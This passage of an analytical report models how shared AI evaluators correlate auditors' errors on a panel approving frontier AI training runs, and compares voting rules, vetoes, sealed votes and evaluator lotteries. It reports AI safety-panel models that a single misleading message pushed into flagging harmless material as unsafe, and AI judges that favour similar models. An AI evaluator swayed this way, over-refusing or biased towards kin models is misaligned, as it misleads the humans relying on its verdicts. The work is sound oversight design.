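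Other tests of AI reviewers found more similarity. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares individual comments on papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two comments by different AI models raised the same criticism 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two comments by different human reviewers. These figures measure shared opinions rather than shared mistakes, since two reviewers may raise the same criticism because it is right.

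An analyst with no data of their own could reasonably try values of r from 0.2 to 0.6 for two different evaluators. This range covers nearly all the pairs in Kohli's test and in the test with planted errors. Even the test with planted errors is easier than judging a training run, because the errors were in a finished paper, while auditors of a training run have to judge forecasts about a model that nobody has built.

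### What AI findings do to the people who read them

Auditors can reject what an evaluator reports, so a panel needs to know how much the reports influence auditors as well as how similar the evaluators are. The advertisement study by Perla and colleagues comes close to the comparison a panel would need. Reviewers watched 15-second advertisements made by AI and marked the scenes in which the product looked wrong. On 60 of these advertisements, most reviewers marked the product wrong in 58 percent of scenes when they could see the AI judges' findings. Two reviewers who could not see the findings marked an average of 26 percent. One of the two had reviewed the same advertisements with the findings two weeks earlier, and marked 57 percent of scenes with them and 19 percent without.

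Agreement between reviewers also rose. Kappa, the usual measure, is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It equals ρ when two reviewers say yes equally often. Kappa was 0.61 with the findings and 0.17 without them. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The two figures come from different reviewers and partly different advertisements, and Perla and colleagues calculated the 0.61 for groups of three reviewers and the 0.17 for a single pair. The interval for the 0.17 runs from 0.02 to 0.31.

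The software may have increased the effect. Reviewers had to respond to every finding, and clicking a thumbs-up copied the finding into their own answers. An auditor who has to write out reasons for a verdict might copy less.

Nobody knows how many of the extra marks were right. On a separate set of 120 scenes, the AI judge for products caught 26 of the 29 defective ones, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Reviewers in the main study accepted 75 percent of its findings. Perla and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of this acceptance was excessive trust.

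The problems that the AI judge missed are more relevant to the panel. Of the 29 product problems that the judge had not flagged in scenes that several reviewers saw, 26 were noticed by only one reviewer each, compared with 30 of the 260 that it had flagged. If D and G approve a training run, two auditors must object to stop it, but a flaw that the evaluator overlooked could easily attract just one objection.

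Two medical studies also found more agreement and better accuracy. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compares pathologists' diagnoses made with and without AI help, and *iSight* provides the tissue-staining figures.

| Task | Kappa without AI findings | Kappa with AI findings | Accuracy with AI findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product errors in advertisements | 0.17 | 0.61 | unknown |
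| Diagnosis of lung tissue | 0.55 | 0.76 | higher |
| Staining of tissue samples | 0.63 | 0.76 | higher |

In the staining test, the AI system was more accurate than the pathologists, both before and after they saw its answers, so they would have done better to copy it every time. Reviewers might also do better to copy an AI system on some parts of a safety case, such as checking arithmetic, but nobody can yet say whether this is true for judging the danger of a new model.

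The trial by Worledge and colleagues, published in July 2026, is the strongest evidence that AI findings can help reviewers without replacing their judgement. Students reviewed requests for default judgments, which a court can grant when somebody sued for a debt does not respond. They had up to ten minutes per case to check whether the claim met seven legal requirements. The AI assistant recommended a verdict on each requirement and quoted the passages that supported it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26 percent less time. They caught most, but not all, of the assistant's mistakes, and were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements.

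Worledge and colleagues do not report whether the assisted students agreed with each other more often, so the trial gives no value for ρ. It does suggest that an analyst should not treat a rise in correlation as harmful by itself. Suppose an evaluator cuts the share of flawed cases each auditor passes from 20 to 10 percent but raises the correlation between their mistakes from 0.1 to 0.5. By Gorbett's formula, two auditors would both pass a flawed case 5.6 percent of the time without the evaluator and 5.5 percent with it. The panel would be about as safe as before and would probably refuse fewer sound runs.

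But the students could check a date or an address against a quoted page within seconds. The most important claims in a safety case are forecasts, which no page in the file can confirm, so auditors may find it much harder to catch an evaluator's mistakes in them. Auditors would also have far more experience than the students and far more than ten minutes, which should make them less dependent on the evaluator. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

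Spiro tested whether AI influenced human forecasters and found no clear influence. The test used 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the start of that month and the following February, the forecasters' combined predictions moved slightly towards those of the AI models, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes. After Spiro adjusted for that, the estimated pull towards the models' predictions was 0.023 (95 percent interval −0.027 to 0.073), where 0 means no pull and 1 means moving all the way to those predictions.

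This is weak evidence that reviewers resist AI findings. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It allowed about two months for people to start using ChatGPT, and Spiro took the AI predictions from later models that nobody could have consulted at the time. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, and they regularly learn whether they were right. Auditors of training runs would rarely get such feedback, and if they refuse a run, they never find out whether it would have been safe.

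Spiro's data also offer weak evidence that avoiding AI does not guarantee independence. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters already tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, though with only five topics this could be chance. But the models learned from human writing, so an auditor who never consults one may still share some of its blind spots.

People's reliance on AI also changes with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced a system that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 percent of the clots it reported at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots and others almost none. These figures don't measure reliance directly, since a radiologist may agree with the system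 after an independent look. They do suggest that a panel should repeat its test at least once a year and whenever the evaluator changes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* warns that repeating the test will be hardest where the supplier updates its system often, as AI companies do.

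## Choosing a rule that still works when evaluators are shared

A panel can give every auditor real power and still approve dangerous runs, because auditors can be wrong. To compare approval rules, a drafter also needs to know how often each rule would produce a wrong decision.

Suppose each auditor wrongly passes an unsafe run with probability 0.1 and wrongly refuses a safe one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that D and G always vote yes, so the auditors decide. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, the panel approves an unsafe run when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

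3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

Now let the mistakes of A1 and A2 have a correlation r of 0.39, the average that Kohli measured between AI judges. By Gorbett's formula, both are wrong with probability 0.1² + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0451. Exactly one of them is wrong with probability 2 × (0.1 − 0.0451) = 0.1098, and the panel then errs only if A3 is wrong too:

0.0451 + 0.1098 × 0.1 = 0.056

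The panel now approves 5.6 percent of unsafe runs, twice as many as before. If A1 and A2 always agree, A3's vote never matters and the panel approves 10 percent, the same as one auditor working alone. The panel wrongly refuses safe runs at the same rates, since it takes two auditors to approve a run and two to refuse it.

If the law required approval from both A3 and the pair that always agrees, the panel would approve an unsafe run only when A3 and the pair were both wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But it would approve a safe run only when both were right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so it would refuse 19 percent of safe runs.

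| Auditors who must approve | Unsafe runs approved: r = 0 | r = 0.39 | r = 1 | Safe runs refused: r = 0 | r = 0.39 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10% |
| A3 and at least one of A1 and A2 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1% | 10.9% | 14.1% | 19% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 27.1% | 23.9% | 19% |

Better auditors would help as much as more independent ones. If each auditor's error rate fell to 5 percent and r stayed at 0.39, two of three auditors would approve 2.4 percent of unsafe runs, slightly fewer than three independent auditors with 10 percent error rates would. Gorbett and colleagues saw a similar effect in AI models when they read the models' verdicts from internal activity instead of written answers. The share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. Each model made fewer mistakes, although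 the mistakes were no less correlated.

### Counting evaluators instead of auditors

One remedy is to split one vote equally between reviewers who share an evaluator. A1 and A2 would then have half a vote each and A3 would have a whole one, and approval would need more than one vote in total. A1 and A2 together would have only one, but A3 and either of them would have one and a half. A law that required approvals from two reviewers who use different evaluators would have the same winning coalitions.

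Either wording gives A3 a veto. A3's Shapley-Shubik index rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the same as D's and G's, while A1 and A2 fall to 0.05 each. The middle row of the table shows the errors. If the law instead counted the pair as a yes only when both voted yes, all three auditors would have to approve, and every panel member would have an index of 0.20. A "one vote per evaluator" rule is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what happens when the pair disagrees.

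Auditors can also move the veto by changing evaluators. If A2 switches to A3's evaluator, A1 becomes the only auditor with a different one, so A1 gains the veto and A3's index falls to 0.05. A developer on good terms with A1 could bring this about just by persuading A2 to switch. To prevent this, the law would have to stop auditors from choosing their own evaluators once a case has begun.

A supplier could also sell one evaluator under two names. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) is based on 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. When Li and Hai asked the same model several times, its mistakes were almost perfectly correlated, and a majority vote over three answers was hardly better than a single answer. The law should therefore define a different evaluator by its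 underlying model, not its name or seller.

Using models from different companies is a weak safeguard against shared mistakes. In Kohli's test, the three pairs with the most similar mistakes all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

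Suppose each auditor follows a different evaluator, but the evaluators share enough blind spots that every pair of auditors has an r of 0.39. If the auditors' mistakes follow the earlier model of partial reliance, with these blind spots as the shared source, the panel approves 7.7 percent of unsafe runs under the two-of-three rule. The figure would be 10 percent if all three always followed one evaluator, so requiring different evaluators would prevent less than a quarter of the wrong approvals.

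A different model also makes mistakes of its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examines 1,995 false alarms by AI reviewers checking another model's work and attributes 187 to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of those, the reviewer said that a feature or tool didn't exist. These numbers are rough because the classification relied on unvalidated keywords. Similarly, an evaluator trained before a new safeguard was invented could easily reject a sound safety case because it believes the safeguard doesn't exist.

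*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers need an outside standard as well as different training. Without one, a second model can only compare a program with others it has seen, and cannot detect a requirement that nobody wrote down. The panel's standard might list the attacks that a company's security must withstand and the tests that would prove it can. Two evaluators could still misread the evidence in the same way, but an auditor could check each finding against the standard instead of relying on another model's assessment.

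### Packing

Counting auditors instead of evaluators also allows packing, in which someone adds auditors who use the same evaluator until they form a majority. For example, suppose three independent auditors, A1, A2 and A3, are joined by A4 and A5, who use A1's evaluator and always vote as A1 does. If approval requires three votes out of five, A1, A4 and A5 decide every case, so A2 and A3 can never change the outcome.

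The change would look like an improvement. If all five auditors were independent, the panel would approve an unsafe run with probability:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

The share of unsafe runs approved appears to fall from 2.8 percent to 0.9 percent, but it actually rises to 10 percent. The Shapley-Shubik index doesn't show the problem either, since it gives each of the five auditors 0.057.

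Auditors can end up sharing an evaluator without anyone planning it. If one evaluator is cheaper or better known than the rest, each new auditor will probably buy it, so a government that adds auditors after a scandal could make the panel worse. Nuclear engineers call this problem common-cause failure, in which several backup systems fail together because they share a part or a design mistake. Among Kohli's nine AI judges, the last four added only 0.22 of an effective vote, and for six of the nine, removing that judge alone made the majority more accurate.

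If approval needed four of the five votes, A1, A4 and A5, which share an evaluator, would also need A2 or A3. That protection would end if another auditor with the same evaluator were added, giving them four votes. Giving each evaluator one vote works better. A1, A4 and A5 would then have one vote between them, A2 and A3 would have one each, and a rule requiring two of the three votes would again approve 2.8 percent of unsafe runs. A veto for A2 or A3 would also remain effective however many auditors were added.

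### Higher quotas and vetoes

Requiring all three auditors to approve is the simplest way to stop more unsafe runs, but at r = 0.39 the panel would then refuse almost a quarter of the safe ones. Li and Hai give a way to decide whether that is worthwhile. They add the share of good proposals that a committee refuses to the share of bad ones that it accepts, after multiplying the second by a weight κ:

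κ = (odds that a proposal is bad) × (cost of accepting a bad one ÷ cost of refusing a good one)

Among the rules in the table at r = 0.39, approval by any two of the three auditors has the lowest total if κ is below 2.1. Approval by A3 and at least one other auditor is best between 2.1 and 9, and approval by all three is best above 9. If one proposed run in 20 is unsafe, the odds of a run being unsafe are 1 to 19. A drafter would then give A3 a veto if a wrong approval is about 40 to 170 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and require all three auditors to approve if it is worse than that.

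Li and Hai tested this approach by using half of their items to choose quotas and the other half to measure losses. Compared with majority voting, quotas chosen on the assumption of independent mistakes reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50. Including the measured correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from accounting for the losses that mistakes cause, which a panel can do before it has a good estimate of r. The evaluators were AI models answering test questions, and human auditors may not behave the same way.

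A unanimous approval can also be less reassuring than a split one. Suppose the three auditors make independent mistakes on safe runs but all follow the same report on unsafe ones. They unanimously approve 73 percent of safe runs and 10 percent of unsafe runs. They approve by two votes to one only when the run is safe, because they never disagree about an unsafe one. Li and Hai show that a weaker version of this can happen whenever reviewers' mistakes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

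A named veto for A3 has the same effect on errors as requiring approvals from different evaluators, but A2 cannot move it by changing suppliers. However, if A3 later adopts the shared evaluator, its veto will no longer add an independent judgment. A developer might also try to win A3 over. If A3 always said yes, the panel would approve 15.5 percent of unsafe runs, because one mistake by A1 or A2 would be enough. This is a serious risk, but it would be the same under the present two-of-three rule, so it isn't a reason to prefer that rule.

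*Decision System Engineering* compares averaging three job interviewers' scores with giving each interviewer a veto. In the model, the interviewers' shared biases affect who gets hired almost equally under both rules. Changing the quota is therefore no substitute for finding at least one auditor with different sources.

### Sealed first votes

Another approach is to keep A1 and A2 from following the evaluator. Each auditor would record a verdict before anyone saw the AI findings, and a clerk would keep the verdicts sealed. The Shapley-Shubik index would not change, but if this reduced the correlation between the votes of A1 and A2 from 0.64 to 0.2, A3's probability of being critical would rise from 0.045 to 0.10.

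An experiment with radiologists suggests that people who see a wrong answer first often adopt it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. There was no real AI system, and the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test cases, so the study measures trust in what people think is AI, not the effect of a real product. Auditors with weeks to study a safety case would probably resist wrong suggestions better than someone rating one image after another.

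The effect was much smaller in everyday practice when the earlier opinion came from a person. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women to compare cases in which the second reader could and couldn't see the first reader's decision. If the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second agreed 74.7 percent of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8 percent when hidden. Among the women the service eventually recalled, 20.6 percent had cancer when the decision was visible and 22.1 percent when it was hidden.

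Screening centres chose their own practice, so this doesn't prove that hiding the decision improved the results. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women in the cases where their decisions stayed hidden, so the centres may have differed in other ways.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried something similar with the committees of outside experts that advise it on difficult applications for drugs and medical devices. Members voted aloud in turn until 2007 and have voted simultaneously since. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, found that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 to 26 percent after the change. Although the committees recommended slightly more drugs than before, a smaller proportion of those drugs later left the market or received the most serious kind of safety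 warning. Other changes in drug regulation over those years could explain part of this.

Because members could no longer wait to hear how others voted, they asked each other more questions before voting and discussed a wider range of topics. This wider discussion accounts for most of the fall in unanimity. Auditors should therefore be free to discuss the evidence before they seal their votes, as long as nobody has yet seen the evaluator's verdict.

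AI reviewers need to be kept separate too. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) describes an experiment in which six AI models received the same message containing a wrong answer. As a result, the average model flagged harmless material as unsafe 87.5 percent of the time, and the majority did so every time. These models erred towards caution, but a misleading passage in a safety case could also push several evaluators towards approval.

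Sealed votes can leak. The English second readers could look up the first decision in paper notes, although they seldom had time. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that British reporting systems also let second readers view the first decision. On the approval panel, neither the developer nor the auditors should control access to the sealed votes. An auditor could also run the evaluator privately before voting, which a clerk would find hard to detect.

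The panel must also decide whether auditors may revise their sealed votes. If the votes are final, the auditors lose whatever they could have learned from the evaluator. Final sealed votes would still lead to fewer wrong approvals than votes with an r of 0.39, unless working without the evaluator raised the error rates of A1 and A2 from 10 percent to more than about 17 percent. If auditors may revise, they may still copy the report, but the clerk will have a record of who changed a vote and why. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes this order for accountants, who would record their own estimate and confidence before seeing the AI output. It leaves open whether an early estimate protects people from bad advice or makes them cling to their own mistakes.

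Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, suggest a third possibility. A person and an AI system judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen either answer decides. In simulations using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on subjects including medical diagnosis and fake news, this method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

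But when the AI system was wrong, this method was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI system was right 77 percent of the time. An approval panel should worry most about cases where the evaluator misses a danger, so giving the evaluator its own vote would be a mistake. Calling in a second person after a disagreement is more useful, and a panel can do that with human votes alone.

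### Who chooses the evaluator

Assigning evaluators by lottery would stop auditors from all choosing the same popular evaluator and stop developers from steering them towards a lenient one. The draw has to exclude evaluators already assigned to another auditor, because if three auditors each drew separately from a pool of five, at least two would get the same evaluator 52 percent of the time. The lottery does not change the approval rule, but it prevents anyone from deciding in advance which auditor will have a different evaluator from the others.

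The best evidence for assignment by lot comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Outside experts repeated a fifth of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

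Under the old system, auditors placed 73 percent of their readings for airborne particles just below the legal limit, but only 19 percent of the repeat measurements fell there. Under the new system, the figures were 39 and 14 percent, so the auditors still understated pollution, but much less. The plants also became cleaner. One common measure of water pollution fell from about 300 to 150 milligrams per litre.

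The extra auditing work and repeat measurements cost about $580 per plant each year. Even a thousand times that would be trivial for a frontier AI company. The researchers introduced the lottery, the central fund and the repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the lottery. In a separate part of the study, they roughly doubled government inspections at some plants and found no significant fall in pollution. Reviewing a company more often may therefore do little unless the reviews have consequences.

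A lottery for the panel would fail if every evaluator in the pool used the same underlying model, or if developers controlled which evaluators could join. A developer might also withdraw after an unlucky draw and apply again. The panel could prevent this by keeping the same draw until it had decided the case. For auditors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and the industry.

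A ban on using the developer's own model as an evaluator is the easiest measure to justify. If A1 and A2 follow an evaluator that D controls, the ban reduces D's index from 1/2 to 1/3. It should also reduce wrong approvals, because AI judges tend to favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. The ban would have to cover models derived from the developer's model. Otherwise, a supplier could slightly modify that model and sell it to the auditors.

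However, the developer's model may be the most capable evaluator available, and a weaker one could miss more dangers. The main alternative might be a competing company's model, but that company would benefit from a refusal and might learn trade secrets from the safety case. The panel could have an independent body run the competitor's model on the body's own computers. It could also admit the developer's evaluation as evidence, as long as no auditor relied on it alone to approve the run.

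### The case against more vetoes

Most of these remedies make approval harder, and opponents of stricter rules can point to three drawbacks. One is delay. Suppose D always meets the deadline, while G and each auditor independently meet it 90 percent of the time. A missed deadline counts as a no, so lateness alone would stop 13 percent of runs under the present rule, 20 percent if A3 had a veto, and 34 percent if all three auditors had to approve.

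Vetoes also encourage bargaining. Under a two-of-three rule, a developer facing unreasonable demands from one auditor can seek approval from the other two. An auditor with a veto could hold out for a larger fee, better access or a policy that has nothing to do with the run. An honest auditor with a veto might also become too cautious, because people would blame it if a run it approved caused a disaster but would never learn which of its refusals were unnecessary.

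At r = 0.39, a panel that reviewed ten safe runs a year would also wrongly refuse about one every two years under a two-of-three rule, and about three every two years if A3 had a veto. Each refusal could delay useful medicines or software, and some developers might move their training to a country without a panel.

Supporters of vetoes can reply that most refusals only postpone a run, while nobody can recover stolen weights or undo a catastrophe. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how common unsafe runs are. To justify A3's veto, a wrong approval must do about 40 times as much harm as a wrong refusal if one run in 20 is unsafe, and about 2,100 times as much if one in 1,000 is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would kill millions of people would accept either figure, but someone who expects damage on the scale of an ordinary cyberattack might accept neither.

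The law can reduce the delay and bargaining without giving up the extra check. It could fix auditors' fees in advance and require auditors who refuse approval to cite a published safety standard. It could also let another independent auditor review a lone objection, as English breast screening does when its two readers disagree.

In a Dutch screening programme without such a review, either reader could recall a woman. According to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reader added 612 recalls to the first reader's 2,928 and found 82 more cancers among 99,013 screenings. That is between six and seven false alarms for every extra cancer. Many people would accept that ratio for a cancer test, but a false alarm about a training run has far more serious consequences than another appointment.

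### A redesigned panel

The five members can stay. A3 works without any AI evaluator's verdict. A1 and A2 draw different evaluators by lot from a pool that excludes the developer's models. All three discuss the evidence and seal a first vote before A1 and A2 see the AI findings. Either may then change its vote if it gives written reasons.

The run goes ahead if D, G and A3 approve, along with at least one of A1 and A2. If A1 and A2 approve but A3 refuses, a reserve auditor R reviews the case without knowing how anyone voted. R also works without an AI evaluator, and its approval can replace A3's. The smallest winning coalitions are D and G with:

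- A1 and A3
- A2 and A3
- A1, A2 and R

The Shapley-Shubik index is 1/3 each for D and G, 2/15 for A3, 1/12 each for A1 and A2, and 1/30 for R. A3 has no veto, but it keeps some power even if A1 and A2 always agree. In that case, if the other votes are coin tosses, A3 is critical with probability 1/16, compared with zero under the present rule.

Suppose every auditor, including R, is wrong 10 percent of the time, and only the mistakes of A1 and A2 are correlated. At r = 0.39, A3 and at least one of A1 and A2 wrongly approve an unsafe run with probability 0.1 × (0.0451 + 0.1098) = 0.0155. The run can also get through if A3 is right but A1, A2 and R are all wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.0451 × 0.1 = 0.0041. In total, about 2 percent of unsafe runs get through.

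| Correlation between the mistakes of A1 and A2 | Unsafe runs approved: present rule | Redesigned panel | Safe runs refused: present rule | Redesigned panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 0.39 | 5.6% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.9% | 10% | 10.9% |

The redesigned panel approves about 2 percent of unsafe runs, however closely A1 and A2 agree, and its refusal rate for safe runs is less than one percentage point higher than the present rule's. At r = 0.39, R would have to review about 8 percent of safe runs and 4 percent of unsafe ones. If one run in 20 is unsafe, this design has lower expected harm than any rule in the first table as long as a wrong approval is between about 4 and 220 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Above 220, the drafter should require all three auditors to approve, and people who consider human extinction a realistic outcome of a training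 run would probably choose that rule.

The law would also have to limit repeat applications. If a developer could submit the same unsafe run three times, and the auditors' errors were independent from one review to the next, the run's chance of being approved at least once would rise from 2 percent to nearly 6 percent. The panel should therefore accept a new application only if the developer has changed the run or its safeguards.

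The design depends most on whether A3 and R are independent. If r were 0.39 for every pair of auditors, including A3 and R, the redesigned panel would approve 7.1 percent of unsafe runs, hardly better than the 7.7 percent under the two-of-three rule. Requiring all three auditors to approve would reduce this to 2.9 percent, but the panel would then refuse 19 percent of safe runs. A government that cannot find two auditors with their own sources and methods would have to accept one of those error rates or train better auditors before relying on the panel.
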